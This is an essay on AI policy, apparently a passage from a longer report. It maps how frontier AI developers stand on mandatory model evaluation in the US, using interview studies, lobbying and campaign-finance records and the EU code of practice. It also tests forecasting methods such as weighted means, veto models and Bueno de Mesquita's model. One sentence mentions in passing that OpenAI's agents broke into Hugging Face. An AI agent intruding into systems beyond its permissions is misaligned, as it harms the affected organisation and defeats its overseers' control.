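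Support was weaker where government was involved. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff averaged 0.5 on notifying a state body before deploying a powerful model, compared with 1.0 for civil society and 1.5 for academics. The groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Still, the pattern fits how coolly OpenAI, Google and Meta received SB 1047, a California bill with a compulsory yearly audit, in 2024. Employees could have liked audits but disliked that bill, or their employers may not have shared their views.

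Wei and colleagues decided not to contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in January and February 2024. This was a reasonable choice for a study of corporate influence, since employees might have defended their employers, but it means that the study's accounts of what companies want come from outsiders. Most of the interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none, though most didn't think that American AI policy had already been captured.

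The interview counts also need careful interpretation, because the interviewer showed people a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but some interviewees might not have mentioned it if it hadn't been in the table.

Both studies are dated, because their interviewees could not have had a view on licensed verifiers under FRONTIER or on the lessons of the Hugging Face breach. More recent interviews have included people closer to the companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had previously worked at one. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research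 one of the most severe and urgent risks.

Field and colleagues asked about "red lines", meaning limits on AI that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. The researchers they interviewed were split on whether such limits were a good idea, though almost all favoured transparency measures. One at a frontier developer said verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another thought that a threshold fixed now would look silly later. These objections are good reasons to doubt a rigid test for release, but they don't amount to opposing mandatory evaluation, since some of the same sceptics wanted compulsory reporting.

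The interviews also produced a prediction that developers would be unlikely to volunteer in a letter. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer when asked whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use. If they are right, a law that requires tests only before public release would miss the models that worry these researchers most. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 expected a growing share of such systems to stay internal. The abstract's looser wording may explain the difference, but the difference still shows how much a count can depend on how someone reads a transcript. One researcher developed the interview codes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the answers behind the charts.

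The seven frontier researchers also probably didn't form their views independently. Participants said their colleagues tended to think as they did, and those at the companies described regular internal discussions that their leaders encouraged. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or professional connections, although Field and colleagues did ask people to suggest someone who might disagree with them. All seven frontier researchers were research scientists, and the list of participants identifies no one from a policy team. The list also omits their employers' names, so an analyst can't use their answers to fill in the row for any one company.

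*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) is a better model of how to prepare for interviews. Before each one, the researchers compiled a dossier on the organisation from its website, press releases and position papers, so they could spend the conversation on what the documents didn't cover. They conducted 15 interviews about the EU AI Act in September and October 2025, held a workshop with 15 participants, and had two people analyse the results. Most participants supported the Act's aims, and companies complained mainly about overlapping rules and paperwork.

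Hacker and colleagues identified "calculated non-compliance" as one theme, which is hard to imagine in a signed consultation response. Anonymity can make people more candid, though an analyst would want to know whether they were describing their own firms or their competitors. The sample is also slanted, because the German AI Association supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers. It included companies "developing or working with" general-purpose AI, a description that would fit a bank that adapts someone else's model.

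| Study | When | People reached | Current staff of leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | 51 survey replies | 25 |
| Wei and colleagues | January–February 2024 | 17 interviews | None |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 interviews | 7, all research scientists |
| Hacker and colleagues | September–October 2025 | 15 interviews and a workshop of 15 | Unknown |

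Two studies published in 2026 avoid the problem of access. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) used experts' advice to design a scoring system for AI policies, which can help an analyst compare bills but not the actors behind them. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied corporate influence through news coverage. They found 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage doesn't require a company's permission, but it is limited to conduct that journalists managed to see.

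The latest interviews in the table took place in October 2025, before FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE existed, so they don't cover anyone's position on those bills. The most valuable new interviews would be with policy staff at Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and with the congressional aides who negotiate with them. The aides are probably easier to reach, because a company can forbid only its own employees to talk to researchers. Even if its staff decline interviews, federal law requires a company to report what it spends on lobbying.

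## What money, lobbying and signatures reveal

Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each company spent more on lobbying than in any previous quarter. Analysts like such records because lobbying, unlike praising audits, costs money. A company that praises audits in public and fights them in private still has to pay someone, ask for particular wording or refuse to sign something, and any of these may leave a record.

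Conduct is also useful evidence when companies say little. The map still has no position on evaluation for Meta, but the company spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first quarter, more than Google, Anthropic and OpenAI combined, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

Even an expensive act is evidence that a company supports regulation only if supporters are more likely than opponents to do it. To use invented figures, suppose an analyst thinks a company is equally likely to support or oppose compulsory audits. If 90 per cent of supporters and 60 per cent of opponents would praise audits publicly, hearing the company praise them raises the chance that it is a supporter only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. If instead the analyst sees the company let an outside evaluator work in its offices, which half of supporters but only 5 per cent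 of opponents would do, the chance rises to 91 per cent. Both sides hire lobbyists, so a large lobbying budget shows that a company cares about regulation but is almost no evidence of which side it is on.

### Lobbying filings

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists reports every quarter what it spent, who lobbied, which issues and bills they worked on, and which agencies and houses of Congress they contacted. It doesn't have to report which side it took, which officials it met or how much it spent on each issue.

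Anthropic's third-quarter list of lobbying issues included children's online safety, export controls, electricity costs for data centres, and Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence". OpenAI's included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and AI safety oversight, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. OpenAI's lobbyists were therefore discussing tests with the government in the same quarter that the company called for mandatory rules. They may have pressed for stricter or milder tests. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that listing an issue doesn't establish support or opposition.

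Changes in lobbying spending are better evidence than totals of how much an issue matters to a company. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026. But that rise has more than one cause, since the company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. And $2.11 million is a tiny sum for a company that Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) values at close to $1 trillion, so Anthropic could easily afford to lobby for a rule it didn't much want.

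Meta's $7.1 million in lobbying spending covers every issue it lobbies on, including social media. Fortune (2026) counted 86 lobbyists working for Meta and 88 for Google's parent, Alphabet, in the first quarter. These figures indicate how much power the companies have.

Published lobbying totals often disagree. The three third-quarter filings add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million in its analysis, "Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists". Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a definition from the tax code, while the other two companies used the one in the lobbying law. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it can't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the filings.

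POGO probably overcounted the three companies' lobbying spending. It reported that they had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it this year, which would be $18.5 million in nine months. Because the third quarter was a record for all three, they could have spent at most about $16 million in that time, based on their own filings. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report to the companies' totals, which already include those fees. Until someone confirms this, the map should use $5.79 million.

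Other totals differ because they cover different organisations. In the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI's for-profit company reported $620,000 and its nonprofit parent another $150,000, according to Axios (2025), so a search for only one of them would miss part of the total. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives almost $130 million for 2025, but that figure covers Washington lobbyists' earnings from all AI-related work.

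### Election spending

Campaign-finance records show which candidates a committee supports or opposes. A super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, must report this and name its donors. This table uses the latest figures for each committee in the two main AI networks, from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), *Building the Future* (2026) and *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

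| Network | Committee | Spent for or against candidates | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big (Democrats) | $18.8 million | 1 December |
| | American Mission (Republicans) | $16.3 million | 22 November |
| | Building the Future | $2.5 million | 1 December |
| | **Total** | **$37.6 million** | |
| Public First | Jobs and Democracy (Democrats) | $18.5 million | 1 December |
| | Defending Our Values (Republicans) | $7.4 million | 22 October |
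| | **Total** | **$25.9 million** | |

The Public First total is probably too low because its Republican figure predates the election. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, gives only $27.9 million for Leading the Future as of 6 November. Most of the gap between Transformer's and Citation Needed's figures must be in American Mission, since they nearly agree on the other two committees. Late filings may explain the gap, but nobody has confirmed this.

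Fundraising totals vary even more. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its official filing for August to December 2025, shows receipts of $50.3 million. The committee claimed $125 million for the same half-year, which NOTUS notes also covered its affiliates and nonprofit groups. By April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). As late as November, Citation Needed could find only $80.8 million in the super PACs' records. The other $59 million or so may have gone to nonprofits, which needn't name their donors, or may have been promised but not yet paid.

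It is also easy to count the same money twice. The official filing lists $25 million from a16z and then attributes $12.5 million of it to each of the firm's two founders, so adding up every line gives $75.1 million in contributions instead of $50.1 million. Think Big received $24.5 million of its $25 million from Leading the Future, so adding the two committees' receipts counts that $24.5 million twice.

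Announced spending needs to be checked against filings. Innovation Council Action, a group that supports Trump's AI policy, was supposed to run a $100 million campaign, but Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record that it had spent anything on federal elections.

The two networks disagreed most clearly over Alex Bores, who helped write New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million for him. A donor might have opposed Bores because the law creates safety duties or because a state imposed them, and the records don't show which.

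Spending also reveals possible alliances. Defending Our Values had spent about $1 million on Celeste Maloy by October, before she helped publish the outline of the SAFE draft. The group may have been supporting someone it already agreed with or trying to win her goodwill, but it can't have been rewarding her for the outline. The map should therefore record a link between them without calling it a coalition.

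It is hard to tell whose money this was. Fortune (2026) attributed $27 million in spending on Bores's race to "the two AI companies". Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First committees, but Anthropic (2026) states that the group can't use the money to influence elections. That restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group with $40 million for policy work can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

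The sources of most of that other money aren't public. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives the group's own total, but the group doesn't have to name its donors. By the end of September it had passed $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy alone. If the group respected Anthropic's condition, all of that $15.4 million came from other donors, most of them unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that Leading the Future's main committee names all its donors, though its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, doesn't.

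### Greg Brockman's donation

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The group has backed Andy Barr, a Senate candidate who wants federal law to override state AI laws, and two candidates who object to "heavy-handed" regulation. Yet in September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against Leading the Future, accuses industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation".

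OpenAI responds that the Brockmans gave personally, not on the company's behalf. The filing supports this as far as the money goes, because it lists two individuals and no payment from OpenAI. Trackers can blur the distinction. Transformer's tracker groups individual gifts by the donor's employer, according to *About This Tracker*. That rule would link OpenAI to Greg Brockman's half of the donation but not to Anna Brockman's, because the filing doesn't give her employer.

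A donor's employer is not enough to establish the firm's position. An employee of Meta's Superintelligence Labs gave $50,000 to Jobs and Democracy, but that does not show that Meta supports the Public First network. A personal gift is better evidence of the firm's position if the donor helps decide that position, the recipient supports what the firm has asked for, and the firm's own conduct is consistent with the gift.

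Brockman easily meets the first condition, since he signed the White House Accord for OpenAI and published its November statement with Sam Altman. He only partly meets the second. OpenAI and Leading the Future both want a national law that overrides at least some state rules, but OpenAI has also asked for mandatory evaluation, and the candidates Reuters describes show no sign of wanting that. On the third condition, OpenAI's lobbying filings don't show which side the company took.

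The dates weaken the charge of hypocrisy. The Brockmans gave the money a year before OpenAI called for mandatory rules and ten months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the company may have changed its mind. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported that the couple later backed out of a promise to give another $25 million. That fits a change of mind, but also a wish to avoid bad publicity.

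An analyst should therefore give Brockman his own row and lower the confidence in OpenAI's entry without reversing it. The same test applies to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave the Public First network $1 million in May. He meets all three conditions, since Anthropic itself funded the network's nonprofit and published the policy he supports. His gift is a fair sign of the company's position, but it adds little to what Anthropic had already disclosed.

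### Amendments and released documents

A request for an amendment can reveal more than any of these payments because it shows which words a company wants to change. California published Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, but nobody has to publish the edits that lobbyists send to congressional staff. Anthropic's draft federal bill became public only because reporters learned of it. The draft broadly matches the company's published framework. This makes both documents more credible, since Anthropic had less reason to try to impress the public in a private draft.

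Public-access laws sometimes bring such requests to light. In the best-known AI example, TIME magazine obtained documents about OpenAI's 2022 lobbying on the EU AI Act through freedom-of-information requests to the European Commission, and published them in June 2023. According to the Commission's record of a June 2022 meeting, OpenAI was worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on transparency and human oversight.

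In a seven-page follow-up paper in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that could have classed a system as high-risk for producing text or images that people might mistake for human work. The company thought rules on labelling AI content would be enough. The version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't include the amendment. OpenAI may have helped to remove it, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so the documents can't show how much influence OpenAI had.

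The disclosure was embarrassing because Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. OpenAI answered that it had written the paper at the request of European policymakers. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want licences for dangerous future models and still think GPT-3 harmless. But the documents showed that OpenAI had resisted strict duties on the products it was then selling, which Altman's testimony left out. The documents are poor evidence of what OpenAI wants from Congress in 2026.

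An American analyst would have trouble repeating TIME's work because the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress. The edits that companies send to the drafters of FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE therefore stay private unless someone leaks them. But OpenAI lobbied the Commerce Department as well as Congress in the third quarter, according to Infobae, and an analyst could ask the department for that correspondence. The department could withhold confidential business information, and its answer might take months or years.

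### Who signed the EU code

A company's signature usually reveals more about its position when other companies refuse to sign. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September, including Meta, which three months earlier had reportedly refused to let the administration vet its models. If a company that resists vetting will sign, the accord's signatures do little to distinguish supporters of mandatory evaluation from opponents.

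The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, divided the companies more clearly. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. It asks developers to have qualified outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for a suitable evaluator and found none.

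By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

xAI's partial signature is the most useful of these responses for mapping positions on mandatory evaluation, because the company could have refused everything, as Meta did, but signed the chapter that includes outside evaluation. Musk had also said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits. Both facts suggest that xAI would accept some compulsory evaluation, although Musk wasn't necessarily speaking for the company.

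Even signing the full code is only moderate evidence of support for an American law. The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply. A company might accept outside evaluators for that reason and still oppose a similar requirement in the United States. IBM signed the code in the same year that it told the White House it preferred voluntary assessments to mandatory audits. The safety chapter placed little burden on IBM because its models were not among the most capable.

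Meta's refusal is even weaker evidence, because Kaplan didn't single out evaluation and Meta may have objected mainly to the copyright chapter. The June refusal of government vetting is better evidence, but it concerns only a release gate, not a yearly audit.

### When the sources conflict

A map should keep statements, interviews and conduct in separate columns, date each entry, and give a range of positions each actor might hold instead of an average. The analyst starts by assuming that the actor might support any version of the rule, and excludes a version only when a dated source gives good reason to. Recent evidence about the specific rule counts for more than old evidence about AI in general, and an act counts for more if an opponent would be unlikely to do it. If two good sources still disagree, both answers stay in the range. The confidence rating shows how surprised the analyst would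 be if the actor's true position were outside the range.

Applied to five frontier developers and a possible US law, the rule gives these entries:

| Developer | Statements | Interviews | Conduct | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory independent evaluation and a way to "block or deter" releases (June 2026) | – | Gave members of Congress a matching draft bill (2026); signed the EU code (2025) | Compulsory evaluation with some power to stop a release | High |
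| OpenAI | Compulsory federal evaluation with no power to block (June 2026); evaluation "gates" (September 2026) | – | Lobbied on model assessments, side unknown (July–September 2026); signed the EU code (2025) | Compulsory evaluation, with or without a power to stop a release | Medium |
| Google | Voluntary tests that later become compulsory (July 2026) | – | Signed the EU code (2025) | Voluntary testing now, approval before release later | Medium |
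| xAI | Musk's support for SB 1047 (August 2024) | – | Signed the EU code's safety chapter (2025) | Any version, though some compulsory evaluation is likelier than none | Low |
| Meta | – | – | Refused the EU code (July 2025); reportedly refused government vetting (June 2026); signed the Accord (September 2026) | Any version, though approval before release is the least likely | Low |

The interview column is empty because the published interviews with company staff don't identify their employers. Meta's row could become more informative soon, because the Accord's signatories have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor. If Meta gives its auditor unreleased models and lets the auditor publish its findings, a yearly audit becomes a much more plausible entry. If Meta hires a firm only to check paperwork, the range should stay as wide as it is now.

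## From positions and power to a forecast

To tell a senator whether an evaluation bill can pass, an analyst has to start with the range of positions each developer might hold, add the other actors, score each one's power, and choose a rule that turns the scores into a prediction. Every step introduces errors, and the choice of rule can change the prediction as much as a serious mistake about a company's position.

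### Scoring power

Reich and Campos (2020), in *A Guide to Applied Political Analysis for Health Reform*, advise analysts to rate each stakeholder's power as high, medium or low based on resources such as money, the capacity to mobilise an organisation or votes, a charismatic leader, a large social media following, and authority to decide. They also suggest asking people whom they would have to go through to raise a concern about a new policy. This is useful because the answer may be someone with no formal role in the decision.

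Nobody has a standard way to weigh these resources against each other. Anthropic has no vote in Congress, so an analyst who counts only formal authority would score its power as zero. One who counts information would score it high, because evaluators need the developers' cooperation and the developers employ many of the people who understand the models. Both scores can be right, because Congress decides whether a law passes but developers have a great deal of influence over how well it works afterwards. It is therefore best to score power over adoption and power over implementation separately.

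Political scientists sometimes avoid these judgements by calculating power from the voting rules. For the Shapley–Shubik index, they take every order in which members could join a coalition one at a time and count how often each member's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose three parties have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a motion needs 51. Of the six possible orders, the largest party is decisive in four and each of the others in one. The party with 49 votes therefore has no more power on this index than the party with one vote.

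The index is precise, but it ignores what the members want and treats every coalition as equally plausible. It would also give every developer, union and safety group a score of zero.

Reich and Campos accept that scoring is subjective. They suggest that team members score separately and then compare, or agree on a score together, which may at least "create shared subjectivity". Scoring separately is better because the gap between two analysts' scores indicates how uncertain the scores are, and that information is lost if they only record an agreed score.

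### An index of support and opposition

Michael Reich, a professor at the Harvard School of Public Health, and the software developer David Cooper built this kind of analysis into PolicyMaker, a standalone program that runs in a web browser. The user works through four steps: defining the policy, listing the players with their positions and power, designing strategies for changing the politics, and estimating how each strategy would affect the players.

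The program treats feasibility as the product of three factors: how many players are mobilised for and against the policy, how powerful each one is, and which side each takes and how strongly. It multiplies each player's power by the intensity of its position. A supporter with an intensity of 5.5 and a power of 4.2 adds 23.1 to the support index. Opponents' scores go into an opposition index. Players who haven't taken a side get a fixed intensity of 5, and their scores go into a separate index.

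An invented example for a bill that requires yearly audits might look like this:

| Player | Side | Intensity | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional majority | Support | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Safety groups | Support | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Developers | Support | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| White House | Oppose | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Investor groups | Oppose | 8 | 5 | 40 |

Support totals 85 and opposition totals 100. According to PolicyMaker's help page, a policy has good chances only if support greatly exceeds opposition, so the chances for mandatory evaluation are poor.

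The user could change that just by listing the groups differently. Twenty organisations signed the September letter to the Senate's leaders. If the user lists each of them separately, with an intensity of 6 and a power of only 1, the safety groups' score rises from 24 to 120 and total support rises to 181. A coalition that acts together should therefore have one row, or its members' power scores should add up to the coalition's.

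The index also counts the White House as 60 points of opposition, which enough supporters can outweigh, but support from twenty more safety groups wouldn't override a president's veto.

The program also averages the expected effects of strategies that affect the same player, which can make adding a weaker strategy appear harmful. If a meeting would raise a senator's support from 2 to 8 and a letter would raise it only to 4, the program forecasts 6 for doing both.

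These faults matter less if the user wants an organized record of each group's position, which is the main use the help page describes. Reich and Campos report that reformers who used political analysis got health financing reforms adopted in Mexico and Turkey, while a similar project in the Dominican Republic failed. They also say that nobody has systematically evaluated the methods of stakeholder analysis. Two successes and a failure can't show whether the analysis helped, because determined reformers with good political connections may be more likely both to commission it and to win.

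### The mean, the median and the veto

PolicyMaker assesses whether a given policy can pass. Other methods are meant to predict which version of a policy will emerge. In the example below, 0 stands for purely voluntary testing and 100 for government approval of every release. All the scores are invented.

| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Weight (power × salience) | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
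| Developers | 50 | 80 | 90 | 7,200 | 360,000 |
| Investor groups | 10 | 50 | 80 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Safety groups | 90 | 40 | 90 | 3,600 | 324,000 |
| Congressional majority | 70 | 90 | 50 | 4,500 | 315,000 |
| White House | 20 | 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **25,300** | **1,159,000** |

The simplest forecast is the weighted mean:

forecast = Σ(power × salience × position) ÷ Σ(power × salience) = 1,159,000 ÷ 25,300 = 45.8

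The formula assumes that everyone bargains and gets something, with the largest concessions going to powerful actors who care most. Its theoretical basis is that, under certain assumptions, it approximates the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal.

The weighted median is the position at which the cumulative weight, counted from the bottom of the scale, reaches half the total, or 12,650. The investor groups and the White House come first, with a combined weight of 10,000. Adding the developers brings this to 17,200, so the median is the developers' position, 50. The median suits a majority vote, in which a proposal in the middle can beat any rival. It is also harder than the mean to manipulate by exaggerating. If the safety groups demanded 100 instead of 90, the mean would rise by 1.4 points and the median would stay at 50.

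Now suppose the developers' public position is insincere and they really want 25. The mean falls to 38.7, and the median falls to 25 because the developers hold the median position. A mistake about their power matters much less. Halving it from 80 to 40 changes the mean only from 45.8 to 45.1, since their stated position is already close to the mean. Power matters more for an actor far from the mean, and doubling the investor groups' power lowers the mean to 40.9. In this example, an analyst with limited time should concentrate on finding out what the developers want and leave their power score rough.

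Neither average accounts for a veto player. Suppose the White House prefers a position of 20, existing rules are at 15, and the White House signs a law only if the law is at least as close to 20 as the existing rules are. Those rules are 5 points away, so the White House accepts anything from 15 to 25 and vetoes anything above 25.

| Forecast | Developers at 50 | Developers at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 45.8 | 38.7 |
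| Weighted median | 50 | 25 |
| Strictest law the White House would sign | 25 | 25 |

If the developers are sincere, both averages predict a law that the president would veto. The upper limit in this model is

limit = 2 × the president's position − the existing rules

so an error of one point in the president's position moves the limit by two points, but moves the weighted mean by only about a quarter of a point. If the White House were really at 30, it would sign anything up to 45. Donald Trump's position on a testing statute is among the least certain on the map, and the veto forecast depends on it more than on anything else.

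The forecast also depends on where the analyst places the rules on the scale. If the four steps from voluntary testing to government approval are evenly spaced, a yearly audit is at 33, and the forecast is that the president vetoes it. If the analyst considers an audit a small step and puts it at 20, the forecast is that he signs it into law. The analyst can easily defend the order of the steps but has to guess the distances between them.

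### How well such forecasts have done

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has made the boldest claims for forecasts of this kind. His original model starts from experts' estimates of each actor's position, salience and influence. For every pair of actors, it then calculates whether one would gain by challenging the other to change position. The challenged actor can give in or resist. If it resists, the result depends on the two sides' relative strength and on who would support them.

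*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) cites evaluations by Feder, made in the context of the CIA's work, that found the model accurate about 90 per cent of the time in more than 1,700 cases. Bueno de Mesquita admits that the meaning of "accurate" is less clear than he would like, since most of the assessments don't explain how accuracy was measured. Green, a critic, pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the inputs had also been right about 90 per cent of the time.

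Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out the comparison that matters, between the model and the analysts. In Feder's evaluation, both pointed in the right direction about nine times in ten, but the model was exactly right about 60 per cent of the time and the analysts half as often. Where they disagreed, the model was right. This is a good answer to Green, and it suggests the calculation added something to the experts' knowledge. But the 90 per cent figure still means little unless we know how hard the questions were, because a forecaster who predicts that Congress will not pass a given bill will nearly always be right.

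Outsiders also found the model hard to check. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011) complained that the open literature contained no clear account of the model, despite coverage in books, newspaper articles and a television documentary. They pieced one together from scattered publications.

The best test comes from *The European Union Decides* (2006), in which researchers ran competing models on the same 162 disputed issues, drawn from 66 legislative proposals by the European Commission. Expert practitioners supplied the positions. The book's concluding chapter, *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén 2006), reports that the weighted mean predicted best. Models built on the formal voting procedure did worst, and Bueno de Mesquita's model did only a bit better. In a smaller trial in 1994, his model had matched or slightly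 beaten the mean, which Schneider and his coauthors attribute to luck.

Achen (2009), in *Evaluating political decision-making models*, compared the models' forecasts for the book. His result was unfavorable to complicated models, and Bueno de Mesquita responded by building a new one and testing it on the same 162 issues. The table gives the errors Bueno de Mesquita reports, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Where he tried more than one way of scoring power, the table uses the version that treats all actors as equally powerful.

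| Method | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita's original model | 30.2 | 20.5 |
| Weighted median | 28.2 | 20.0 |
| Weighted mean | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's new model | 22.8 | 12.7 |

The new model and the weighted mean are almost equally accurate. But on nine other issues, for which experts had also estimated each actor's resolve, the new model had a mean error of 8.9, against 11.8 for the weighted mean. Nine issues is a very small sample, and the model's inventor ran the test himself. Still, when he replaced the resolve estimates with a constant, the new model's mean error on those issues rose to about 22, which is some evidence that resolve is worth asking experts about.

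The elaborate power scores did not make the forecast more accurate in this test. When Bueno de Mesquita weighted the mean by the voting-power index on issues that a majority could decide, the forecast's error rose slightly, from 22.5 to 23.7.

Even the smallest of these errors is large for this purpose. An error of 22.5 points either side of the invented forecast of 45.8 gives a range from 23 to 68. With evenly spaced steps, that runs from something weaker than a yearly audit to testing by a licensed private body. The senator already knew that the outcome would probably fall within that range. A few very bad misses pulled the average error above the typical one, but nobody can tell in advance which forecasts will miss badly.

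The weighted mean is likely to do worse on Congress. Schneider and colleagues attribute its success to a strong European norm of unanimity. Governments concede on issues that matter more to others because they expect the same treatment later, and coalitions change from one issue to the next. In Congress, the parties are more stable, and a majority that can pass a bill alone has less reason to concede. The European data also contain only proposals that ended in a decision, so the method can estimate what a law would contain if Congress passed one, but it hasn't been tested on predicting whether Congress would pass one.

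A later study suggests adding the cost of having no agreement. In *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, Franchino and Mariotto (2022) studied European negotiations between 1997 and 2013 in which failure would have been very costly. They confirmed that the weighted mean was accurate, but found that a procedural model also did well once it included this cost. They suspect that earlier procedural models did badly partly because researchers had misjudged it. The procedural model was more sensitive to errors in the data, as the veto limit is in the invented example. Junge and Koenig (2007) likewise concluded that researchers should work harder to specify the actors' preferences accurately.

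A correct forecast also may not vindicate the reasoning behind it. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union*, noted that researchers had compared the models only with final outcomes, although each model also predicts how individual actors shift position. Bueno de Mesquita, in his comment on the European project, *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, calls even comparative tests of accuracy "exceptionally rare" in political science. Nobody has yet published such a test for AI legislation.

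### Congress after the November election

For the new Congress, which opens on 3 January 2027, counting votes is more reliable than any of these formulas. The table uses the smallest majorities the Democrats expect and assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
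| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A bill would pass more easily in the House than in the Senate, because Democratic leaders in the House could lose 41 of their own members and still pass it. In the Senate, Josh Hawley has already sponsored a bill requiring testing, so supporters would need three more Republicans. The September negotiations suggest that others might be willing to back it, but a concession on state law that wins three Republicans could lose more than three Democrats.

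The majority could abolish the filibuster for legislation and pass a bill with 51 votes. That wouldn't help with a bill the president intended to veto, because a bill without the 60 votes to end a filibuster can't reach the 67 needed to override him. Trump is due to remain in office throughout the coming Congress, so the election has made him the most important veto player on evaluation.

An override isn't impossible. In January 2021, Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the annual defence bill with large majorities of both parties. Members who wouldn't defy a president over a separate AI bill may do so over a defence bill that includes soldiers' pay. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House already want restrictions on chip exports in this year's defence bill, and supporters of mandatory evaluation could try to add it to next year's.

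Lori Trahan seems to be making it harder to win the votes she would need. Her revised FRONTIER Act would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. That would make sense if she wants a strong bill to pass the House and shape the debate. But if she wants a law before 2029, losing Obernolte would hurt her chances, because he might win over some of the 31 Republicans.

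State legislatures could change the president's calculation more than Congress can. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Suppose new state laws raised the existing rules from 15 to 60 on the invented scale. A president at 20 would then sign a federal law at 50 if it displaced them, because 50 is closer than 60 to what he wants. But he would have no reason to sign a bill like the revised FRONTIER Act, which lets stricter state laws stand. Pre-empting state laws may therefore be the strongest inducement that supporters of evaluation can offer him. Many of them would refuse to offer it, and they could be right to refuse if the state laws were good enough.

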